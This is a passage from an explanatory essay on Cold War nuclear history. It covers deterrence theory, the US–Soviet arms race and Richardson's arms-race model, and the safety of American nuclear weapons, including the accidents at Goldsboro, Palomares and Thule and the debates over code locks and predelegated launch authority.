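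Scott Sagan, who later ran the surveys on nuclear use with Valentino, challenged Waltz on this point. In *More Will Be Worse*, he argued that stable deterrence has three requirements: the country that is ahead must not launch a preventive war, both sides must build forces that can survive an attack, and the weapons must not go off by accident or without authority. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements out of self-interest. Sagan replied that armed forces follow routines and protect their own concerns. Officers also tend to favour decisive offensives and leave the postwar world to politicians, so he thought they needed strong civilian control. He compared the superpowers' survival to "walking across thin ice". The National Interest's review of the debate, *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, reports that Sagan expected deterrence to break down eventually in South Asia.

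On Sagan's view, it matters who got the bomb first, and American civilian control was an advantage. That advantage was smaller over the Soviet Union than over some later nuclear states, because Stalin also kept his early bombs away from his generals.

The United States became vulnerable later than the Soviet Union, which still had few ways of reaching North America in the early 1950s. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood above ground and took hours to prepare for launch. The United States sent its first submarine with long-range nuclear missiles on patrol in November 1960 and put missiles in underground silos soon afterwards. The Soviet Union did not have such forces in large numbers until the second half of the 1960s.

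In those years American leaders considered and rejected preventive war, but a pre-emptive strike in a crisis was a separate danger. American commanders had reason to want to destroy Soviet forces on the ground, and Soviet commanders had reason to fear this. The most serious superpower crises, from Berlin in 1948 to Cuba in 1962, also fell in this period or just before it. Jervis wrote in 1988 that more than a quarter of a century had passed without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. The theory predicts this pattern, but other things also changed in the early 1960s. The Berlin Wall had made a further fight over the city less likely, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments.

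Trager's model gives a reason to think that vulnerable nuclear forces also had a calming effect. If any clash between American and Soviet troops might have led to a nuclear first strike, both governments had more reason to avoid one. War may therefore have been less likely during the transition than between two powers with secure nuclear forces, but more likely to become nuclear if it began.

### Would another order have been safer?

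The earlier formula helps to compare a clear lead with a near tie. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *F* (deaths if it strikes first) | *S* (deaths if the rival strikes first) | Striking first pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, both forces exposed: either side | 2 million | 20 million | 10% |
| Clear lead: the leading side | 1 million | 10 million | 10% |
| Clear lead: the trailing side | 90 million | 100 million | 90% |
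| Both forces secure: either side | 95 million | 100 million | 95% |

In a near tie, both governments might strike on a modest suspicion, and each one's fear increases the other's. When one government has a clear lead, only that government might do so, because the trailing one would be destroyed whether it struck first or not. A clear lead is therefore safer, as long as the leading government can restrain itself. A government that cared at all about the millions of foreigners it would kill would need much stronger grounds for attacking than the formula suggests, and this is where the first owner's character matters most.

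By this reasoning, the long American lead probably made the transition less dangerous than a near tie in the 1950s would have been. Two governments that reached the bomb together would each have had a few weapons on a few airfields. Long-range missiles would have arrived soon afterwards, probably before either side knew how to protect them. A war between such small arsenals would have killed fewer people but been easier to start.

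A Soviet lead would have given the same kind of protection only while it lasted, and it would probably have been short. The United States lost its lead slowly and was still well ahead in 1962, so it had time to get used to the idea of Soviet retaliation. With its much larger economy, it would have overtaken Stalin within a few years. In Powell's model of preventive war, a shift that large and fast is the most dangerous kind. Stalin's first bombs could not have reached American factories, though, so he would have been tempted to use his short lead to threaten or invade Western Europe.

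## Which side drove the nuclear arms race?

The long American lead gave both governments time to get used to mutual deterrence. It may also have started the buildup of tens of thousands of weapons, which would have made any war far worse. That danger counts against American first possession if the Soviet Union armed mainly because the United States had, but not if the Cold War would have led to an arms race whichever country got the bomb first.

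### How the arsenals grew

The standard public estimates of nuclear stockpiles come from the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The table's figures up to 2000 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reprints the column's yearly estimates. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a web page that has since been updated. These figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

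| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | American warheads for each Soviet or Russian one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 12.7 |
| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 24,304 | 30,062 | 0.8 |
| 1990 | 21,004 | 37,000 | 0.6 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 0.9 |

The American figures are older estimates, which run too high in the 1950s. For 1955, the table that CNDP reprints has 3,057 American warheads, while Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* has 2,422. By 1965 the two differ by less than 3 per cent. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Norris. The Soviet arsenal overtook it in 1978 and peaked at about 45,000 in 1986, when the world total was about 70,000. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that governments have built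 more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, 53 per cent of them American and 44 per cent Soviet or Russian.

Warhead counts understate how fast the danger grew in the 1950s. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran 1997) lists the total yield of the American stockpile as 73 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) in 1953 and 20,491 in 1960. In his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway mentions a study from Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal, but that by 1957 its arsenal could have turned the country into a radioactive desert.

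The United States was usually first with each new weapon.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Intercontinental bombers in service | 1948, though not fully operational until 1951 | 1956 |
| First test of a full-scale, two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| First successful test of an intercontinental missile | November 1958 | August 1957 |
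| Intercontinental missiles ready to launch | October 1959 | 1960 |
| Ballistic missiles on submarines | November 1960 | 1958, with a much shorter range |
| Missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads | August 1970 | 1975 |

The arsenals have shrunk since 1986, mostly in the 1990s. At the beginning of 2026, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, nine countries had about 12,187 warheads. Russia and the United States had 86 per cent of them, and China came next with about 620. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available to armed forces has reached about 9,745, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that it rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber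 the ones dismantled each year.

Most of the treaties that limited these weapons have lapsed. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, three years after the two countries stopped exchanging data under it. No treaty now limits the size of either arsenal. According to The Washington Times (2026), Russia could put more warheads on its modernised missiles, and the United States could load more onto existing launchers or reactivate empty ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still obliges both to negotiate towards disarmament, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think the nuclear states' plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's spirit.

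### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who also pioneered weather forecasting, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. He tested it on European military budgets from before the First World War. Let *x* be the amount of arms that one country has and *y* the amount that its rival has. The rates at which they change are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

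d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* cover every motive that does not depend on the rival's arsenal, such as ambition, a grievance, or armed services that want new weapons.

Suppose the country with arsenal *x* adds one unit. Its rival will eventually add *l*/*b* units in reply, and the first country will then add *kl*/*ab* units in reply to that. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, each round is smaller than the last and the arsenals settle at

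*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

If *kl* is greater than *ab*, each round is larger than the last and the arsenals grow without limit.

For example, let *x* be American arms and *y* Soviet arms, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *k* = *l* = 0.5. Suppose the United States has its own motive to arm, *g* = 10, and the Soviet Union has none, *h* = 0. The arsenals settle at 10/0.75 = 13.3 and 5/0.75 = 6.7. The Soviet Union ends up with half as many weapons as the United States, even though it arms only in response. The United States ends up with a third more than the 10 it would have built if neither country had reacted to the other. Both arsenals result from the American motive, since with *g* at zero neither country would have any weapons.

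If *k* and *l* are raised to 1.2 and everything else stays the same, the arsenals grow from zero to about 45 and 41 after five units of time, 162 and 157 after ten, and 1,342 and 1,338 after twenty. The American lead never exceeds about 4.5, so it becomes trivial relative to the totals. In a runaway race, an observer who saw only the two large arsenals could not tell which country had started it.

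Budgets are limited, so no arms race grows without limit, and Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The model still helps clarify what people disagree about. Those who blame the rivalry think that *k* and *l* were large, while those who blame American politics think that most of the American build-up came from *g* and would have happened against almost any rival.

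### Reaction, domestic pressure, or no race at all

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known statement of the action-reaction model, the theory that each side builds mainly in response to the other. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that any build-up by one side, or even a realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction by the other. He used his own decisions as the example. In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many within a few years, so as insurance the United States built more than it turned out to need. McNamara thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a response to this. He had a reason to stress the danger of provoking a reaction, since he was arguing against a large missile defence system that Congress and the military wanted.

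The known facts about Soviet decisions fit McNamara's account fairly well. Holloway describes the Soviet attitude as imitation, the belief that if the Americans had a weapon, the Soviet Union must have it too. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in numbers of weapons because they believed that the Americans would not treat them as equals until they had as many or a few more. Military planners did not need that many to destroy particular targets.

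American decisions fit the action-reaction model less well. The political scientists Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued in 1975 that the model left out the armed services, laboratories and budget committees that produced American weapons. A new missile could take ten years or more to develop, so it was seldom a prompt response to a Soviet move. Norris attributes the size and variety of the American arsenal, about 66,500 weapons of some 100 types, to competition between the Army, Navy and Air Force, a belief that superiority brought security, and a "hyperactive" definition of deterrence. Planners who wanted a choice of yields for every contingency also needed several kinds of bomb because, according to Norris and Cochran, an early bomb could explode at only one yield.

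Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), which compares how the two countries developed new weapons, suggests that each account is right about one country. In the United States, scientists and officers thought of new weapons and then looked for support higher up. In the Soviet Union, the leadership tightly controlled resources and usually ordered a major new weapon only after a foreign one had appeared. If this is right, the American system would tend to produce new weapons and the Soviet system to copy them, even if the two governments had the same intentions.

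The strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned whether the United States was racing at all. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, he showed that the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had usually been too low, and that inflation-adjusted American spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen since the 1950s. The stockpile figures partly support him. The total yield of the American stockpile fell from 20,491 megatons in 1960 to 7,368 in 1975, and the number of American warheads fell after 1967, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing.

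But Wohlstetter's measures don't capture improvements in quality. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in both the late 1960s and 1975. By 1975, however, 550 of them could carry three warheads each, which raised the number of warheads the whole force could deliver from 1,054 to 2,154. American submarines got missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each. Total yield fell partly because the United States was replacing large, inaccurate weapons with smaller, more precise ones in the early 1970s.

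### What the numbers can show

The Nuclear Notebook figures allow a rough check on which country was reacting to the other. In Richardson's model, a country that reacts strongly to its rival should add the most weapons when the rival has the most.

| Decade | Soviet warheads at the start | Change in American warheads | American warheads at the start | Change in Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
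| 1950–60 | 5 | +20,065 | 369 | +1,600 |
| 1960–70 | 1,605 | +6,228 | 20,434 | +10,038 |
| 1970–80 | 11,643 | −2,358 | 26,662 | +18,419 |
| 1980–90 | 30,062 | −3,300 | 24,304 | +6,938 |

The Soviet Union built slowly while the American arsenal was small and quickly once it was large. The United States added the most weapons when the Soviet Union had almost none, and cut its stockpile when the Soviet one was growing fastest. The United States therefore appears to have led the race and the Soviet Union to have followed. However, four decades is a very small sample, and the Soviet Union, which was poorer and started later, would have built most of its weapons later even if it had ignored its rival.

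Political scientists have run more formal tests, mostly on military budgets, and have had trouble finding the expected reactions between rivals. In 1977 Charles Ostrom compared an arms-race model of American defence spending with one based on bargaining between government departments, and neither clearly performed better. In 1981 Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found that domestic politics and economics explained American, Soviet and Chinese spending better than the rivals' spending did. In the same year Stephen Majeski and David Jones found that, for most of the pairs of countries they examined, knowing one country's past spending did not improve forecasts of its rival's.

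These negative results are weak for several reasons. The Soviet Union kept its real military budget secret, so researchers had to rely on American estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, which changed the data researchers used. Nuclear weapons were also a fairly small part of both budgets, and a series of annual figures from 1949 has only a few dozen entries.

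A government may also react to what it expects its rival to do. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that if the superpowers anticipated each other, their spending would change at about the same time, and one side's past budgets would not help forecast the other's. A test for delayed responses would find no reaction, even though both governments were watching each other closely. Documents on particular decisions are a better guide to motives than budget figures, and the records on the hydrogen bomb are the most detailed.

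### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the October meeting advised against it. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, warned that such a bomb could become a weapon of genocide, and hoped the United States could set an example by not building one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought nobody could develop the weapon without a test, which other countries could detect. Both groups believed the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

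Another objection to the hydrogen bomb was that nobody knew how to make one. The design Teller had been working on since the war turned out not to work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam didn't find a better one until early 1951.

Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said it could, he decided to go ahead with an American one. He was reacting to the Soviet atomic test and to what the Soviet Union might do next, but he was also under pressure at home. The Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, as did McMahon and most of the congressional committee he chaired, and a senator had revealed the secret debate on television the previous November.

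Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb was already under way. According to Holloway, spies had reported that Teller was working on the idea, and in 1946 a few Soviet scientists wrote a short report saying that it was probably feasible. In 1948 Fuchs passed on what the Americans had discussed at a Los Alamos conference two years earlier, and the Soviet leadership set up two study groups. Zeldovich's group saw Fuchs's material, but the physicist Igor Tamm's group did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with his own design, which used layers of fusion fuel and uranium. In the summer of 1949 the scientists met at the weapons laboratory and recommended going ahead.

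Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing with their recommendation, and he still did not act for five months after the test succeeded on 29 August. Then American newspapers reported Truman's decision. Beria at once asked Kurchatov and others to draft decrees, and in late February 1950 Stalin signed two of them, one for the bomb and one for the lithium it would need. In a covering letter, Beria called the weapon difficult and expensive, but he thought the Soviet Union needed one because the Americans would have one. The American announcement therefore made a national priority of a research project that stolen American research had helped to start.

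The Soviet Union did not copy every American step. Its scientists learned little from the first full-scale American thermonuclear test, in November 1952. They did not know that it had yielded about 10 megatons and were not sure that it had involved fusion. In August 1953 they tested Sakharov's layered bomb, which yielded about 400 kilotons. The American test of March 1954 had more effect, because Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris which showed that the explosion was thermonuclear. Within months the Soviet scientists had found the two-stage design. In November 1955 their leaders told Khrushchev that the Americans had probably found it too, judging by the size of their explosions. That they had to infer this suggests that they had not copied the design.

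Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would not have held back even if the United States had. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them. They would have taken an American halt for a trick, or for a sign of weakness or stupidity, and pressed on either way. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, and he later became one of the Soviet Union's best-known dissidents, so he had no reason to flatter Stalin. But in 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in political decisions, and the documents that Holloway cites show that Beria was in less of a hurry than Sakharov's judgement implies. The documents and Sakharov's judgement are compatible if American restraint would have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it.

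Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that restraint was worth trying anyway because failure would have cost little. The United States could have resumed work after a Soviet test and caught up quickly. In the meantime it would have had its large stock of atomic bombs, including a fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than Sakharov's layered one. York's argument can be set against Sakharov's. Let *r* be the chance that the Soviet Union would have returned the restraint, *G* the gain if it did, and *L* the loss if it did not. Restraint is worth trying if

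*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*.

If a world without hydrogen bombs was worth twenty times what the United States would lose by starting late, a chance of about 5 per cent would have been enough. Sakharov's judgement would put *r* lower than that. But Truman never offered a pledge, so Stalin never had to answer one, and even a refusal might have given both countries a few more years without the weapon. York was also writing with hindsight. In January 1950 Truman could not know that the loss would be small, and his best evidence that it would be was the committee's argument about the atomic stockpile.

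### The bomber and missile gaps

Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb responded to a real Soviet programme, although his advisers knew little about it. Later in the 1950s the United States twice reacted to Soviet forces that barely existed.

According to *Are you really in a race?*, official American intelligence estimates from 1954 to 1957 predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers. Norris and Cochran count 40 Soviet long-range bombers in service at the end of 1956 and 121 at the end of 1960, when American bombers could carry about 3,080 nuclear bombs and Soviet bombers about 350. Half of the 40 bombers in 1956 were M-4s, which, according to *Are you really in a race?*, could not reach the continental United States because of design flaws.

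*Are you really in a race?* also presents the American fleet, which grew to more than 2,500 bombers, as a response to the mistaken estimates. This overstates their effect. Most of the fleet were B-47s, medium-range aircraft that needed overseas bases or refuelling in the air. More than 1,100 of them could already carry hydrogen bombs by April 1956, when the scare was at its height, so the Air Force must have ordered them before then. The scare had more effect on the intercontinental B-52, because Congress voted more money for it than Eisenhower had requested.

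The missile gap was a bigger mistake. After the Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, that October, the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. The new estimate of 1961 was that the Soviet Union had only four missiles and the United States about forty. Norris and Cochran's figures imply that the Soviet Union had about ten by the end of that year and fewer than forty at the end of 1962.

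Ellsberg later concluded that the number undermined the forecasts and also counted against the assumption that Khrushchev was planning world conquest, on which much of RAND's work depended. Khrushchev had passed up his only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States.

The American build-up continued after the missile estimates were corrected. The first Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that could be launched within minutes, went on alert on 27 October 1962, more than a year after the new estimate. By April 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them. McNamara's argument that the missiles were insurance explains part of this, since the Soviet Union could have built more missiles and eventually did. But Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, a 1980 study of the Kennedy administration's missile decisions, concluded that the final number depended heavily on bargaining with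 the Air Force and Congress. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. In Richardson's terms, the false estimates gave the United States a reason to react, and *g* kept the programme going after that reason was gone.

How the Americans announced the truth also mattered. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear to Moscow in a speech that Washington knew there was no missile gap. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the speech came four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and Soviet leaders took it as a deliberate humiliation. The essay wrongly describes the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb nine days later as an immediate response, since Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech may well have encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, where shorter-range weapons could reach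 American cities.

The Soviet Union also made mistakes of this kind. In the 1970s it assumed that the United States was cheating on the new treaty against biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Nixon administration had in fact shut down the American programme. American estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 surprised the Americans, and the underestimates of the 1960s that Wohlstetter described followed the overestimates of the 1950s. The Pentagon's forecasts may have been too high again more recently. About five years ago it predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) finds that this has not happened so far.

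False estimates also matter for the statistical tests. In 1958 American officials were reacting strongly to a Soviet missile force that existed only in their forecasts. A regression on the true Soviet numbers would show an American missile buildup with no apparent cause.

### How much came from being first?

The clearest effect of America getting the bomb first was to speed up Soviet weapons development. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a small laboratory project into a crash programme. Truman's announcement that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb had much the same effect on Soviet hydrogen bomb work. Without the American examples, the Soviet Union would probably have built both weapons some years later.

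The intercontinental missile helps separate the effects of being first and being rich on the size of the arsenals. The Soviet Union tested one first, but four years later the Americans were ahead by ten to one. The Soviet lead had provoked a much larger American effort than anything Moscow attempted at the time. The United States had a far larger economy and three services competing for nuclear missions, so it would presumably have responded the same way if the Soviet Union had also been first with the atomic bomb. By 1960 the two stockpiles might have looked much as they actually did.

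American first possession explains less of the Soviet build-up as time goes on. The Soviet arsenal peaked 37 years after the first Soviet test and about eight years after it overtook the American one. The wish to match the Americans explains the growth up to the 1970s, but hardly the 20,000 warheads added after the Soviet Union drew level. By then the Soviet arms industry was probably driving the build-up itself, as the American one had in the 1950s. Roughly, American first possession explains when the Soviet Union started and whose designs it followed, while the rivalry and domestic pressure on both sides explain most of the 70,000 warheads.

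The "better us first" argument is complicated by the fact that the United States showed restraint in using the bomb after 1945 but not in building it. It added about 20,000 warheads in the 1950s, while the Soviet Union had 1,605 at the end of the decade. This buildup counts against American first possession only if another first owner would have built fewer warheads. That seems unlikely of the Soviet Union, which went on to build 45,000.

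## Did the first nuclear power make its weapons and command systems safe?

A nuclear weapon must always explode when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem, because many measures that serve one aim work against the other. A bomb on an aircraft ready to take off may survive a surprise attack, but it is more exposed to a fuel fire or a pilot's mistake. A lock that stops a thief can also stop a commander who has lost contact with Washington. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear weapons to keep both safe and usable.

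### When the safety measures came

Crews carried the nuclear core of early bombs separately and inserted it only when needed, so an accident could set off the chemical explosive but not a nuclear explosion. This was very safe but slow. From 1957 designers sealed the core inside the weapon, which made it ready at once. Safety then depended on designing the weapon so that if a crash or fire set off the explosive at one point, the blast would be too lopsided to squeeze the core into a nuclear explosion.

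The stockpile figures in the table are official counts that the government has since released, rounded.

| Year | Measure | American weapons at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Core kept apart from the bomb | 2 |
| 1957 | Sealed weapons, designed not to give a nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at one point | 5,500 |
| 1962 | President Kennedy orders code locks for weapons in Europe | 25,500 |
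| 1968 | Pentagon sets numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation | 29,600 |
| 1977 | First bomb with the modern electrical safety system | 25,500 |
| 1990 | The Drell panel reviews the whole arsenal | 21,400 |

The 1968 limits required the chance of a weapon going off unintentionally to be less than one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a crash. The 1977 system was the first designed to meet them reliably. It puts the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier that only a very unusual signal can open, and it includes a component that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon. The yearly counts of U.S. nuclear weapons add up to about half a million weapon-years before the first weapon with this system entered service.

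The older weapons stayed in use. The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013) that managers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, warned the government in 1974 that some bombs on alert aircraft were not safe enough. In May 1990 Energy Department officials told senators that all the weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories cast doubt on this at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to investigate. Drell, Foster and Townes reported in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) that the government had already taken a short-range missile off its alert bombers because an accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

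*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group critical of the laboratories, concluded a few years later that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons involved. Much of the improvement therefore came from the end of the Cold War. *The history of nuclear weapon safety devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reported that many early weapons still had no modern barrier and no room to install one.

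### The accidents

The official list of serious U.S. nuclear weapons accidents has 32 entries from 1950 to 1980. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints it with comments by the Center for Defense Information, a research group run by retired officers. None of the accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion. According to the Defense Department's summaries, the chemical explosive in a weapon, or in parts of one, went off in ten of them. The centre adds an eleventh, the 1968 crash at Thule in Greenland. Two accidents, at Thule and at Palomares in Spain, spread radioactive material widely.

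| Period | Accidents on the official list | Weapon-years (approximate) | Weapon-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| 1956–60 | 15 | 48,000 | 3,200 |
| 1961–68 | 11 | 230,000 | 21,000 |
| 1969–80 | 1 | 310,000 | 310,000 |

The accident rate per weapon fell about two-hundredfold. But most of the accidents involved aircraft, and the steepest fall came after the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968. The Defense Department said it stopped because of the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. The accident rate probably fell more because the weapons were moved around less than because of better engineering.

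The absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents also offers only limited reassurance. In 14 of them, according to the official account, the core was absent or separate from the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Even if each of the other 18 had carried a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about one chance in twenty of seeing none. Engineers have good reasons to think the real risk was much lower, but those reasons come from tests and design, not from the accident record.

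On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute, as it would have done in an attack, and went through most of its arming steps. The other broke apart in a waterlogged field. The Air Force dug down 50 feet without recovering all of the bomb's uranium, then bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted four safety devices, three of which gave no protection when the aircraft broke up. The fourth was a simple low-voltage switch, which he thought a short circuit in the wreck could plausibly have bypassed. The Center for Defense Information repeats Daniel Ellsberg's higher count of five failures among six devices. It also overstates the yield of each bomb, giving 24 megatons for a type that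 yielded a little under 4.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it over Palomares, Spain, and seven of the eleven crew members on the two aircraft died. The chemical explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium, but the bombs' one-point safety design prevented a nuclear explosion. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants home, and the Navy took eighty days to find and raise a bomb that had fallen into the sea.

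Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in a B-52 near the Thule air base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew escaped. The bomber hit the sea ice and burned, and the chemical explosive in its four bombs probably went off. Again there was no nuclear explosion, but the crash contaminated 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow and water. Denmark, which owns Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons there. Within days, Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons removed from airborne alert aircraft.

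The last accident on the list shows that a small mistake could cause a serious accident. On the evening of 18 September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man, injuring 21 others and throwing the warhead, which stayed intact, about 600 feet. According to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), this accident prompted the Pentagon to compile its list.

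The Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents is incomplete. The Pentagon named 17 accidents in 1968 and 32 after the Damascus accident, but Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, note that the list still omits four accidents in 1962 with Thor rockets launched from Johnston Island in the Pacific. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, most of them presumably minor. According to the list's introduction, aircraft never carry nuclear weapons on training flights, but its third entry is a training flight that crashed in Ohio in 1950 with a bomb aboard.

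### Locks, and the officers who did not want them

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code from higher authority. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in December 1960 and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with a single American sentry to prevent unauthorised use.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of increasing difficulty: to stop a deranged individual, to satisfy the law on American control, to stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and to make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available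 locks would probably achieve the first and discourage the third. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

Many officers disliked the locks. They feared that a code might not arrive in time, and they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted. Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the codes, and that in an emergency Washington could release them to the officer beside the weapon. This made the locks easier to accept, but their value then depended on who held the codes.

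In March 1963 the government gave locks for nuclear weapons in Europe the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The American missile force adopted locks more slowly. That August the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman until it had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The doc.surf online encyclopedia entry *Permissive action link* states that the defence secretary found in 1974 that some short-range weapons still had no locks. The Navy had no code locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, because a submarine might lose contact with headquarters when it had to fire.

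In 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that the Strategic Air Command had set the missile's new launch codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. McNamara, who had ordered the locks, was shocked when Blair told him. In 2014 the Air Force denied that it had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. No published document settles the dispute. Even if Blair was right, one person could not have launched a missile, because the procedure required two officers in one control centre and, normally, a second crew elsewhere.

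### Authority given in advance

Predelegation is the clearest case of American leaders choosing "always" over "never". In the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower first authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. In May 1957 he extended this authority to cases in which an attack had begun and nobody could reach the president. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed orders that followed, which covered the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others.

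Eisenhower edited the draft orders himself because he feared that someone might assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read the orders. But the orders did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If the Soviet army had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone.

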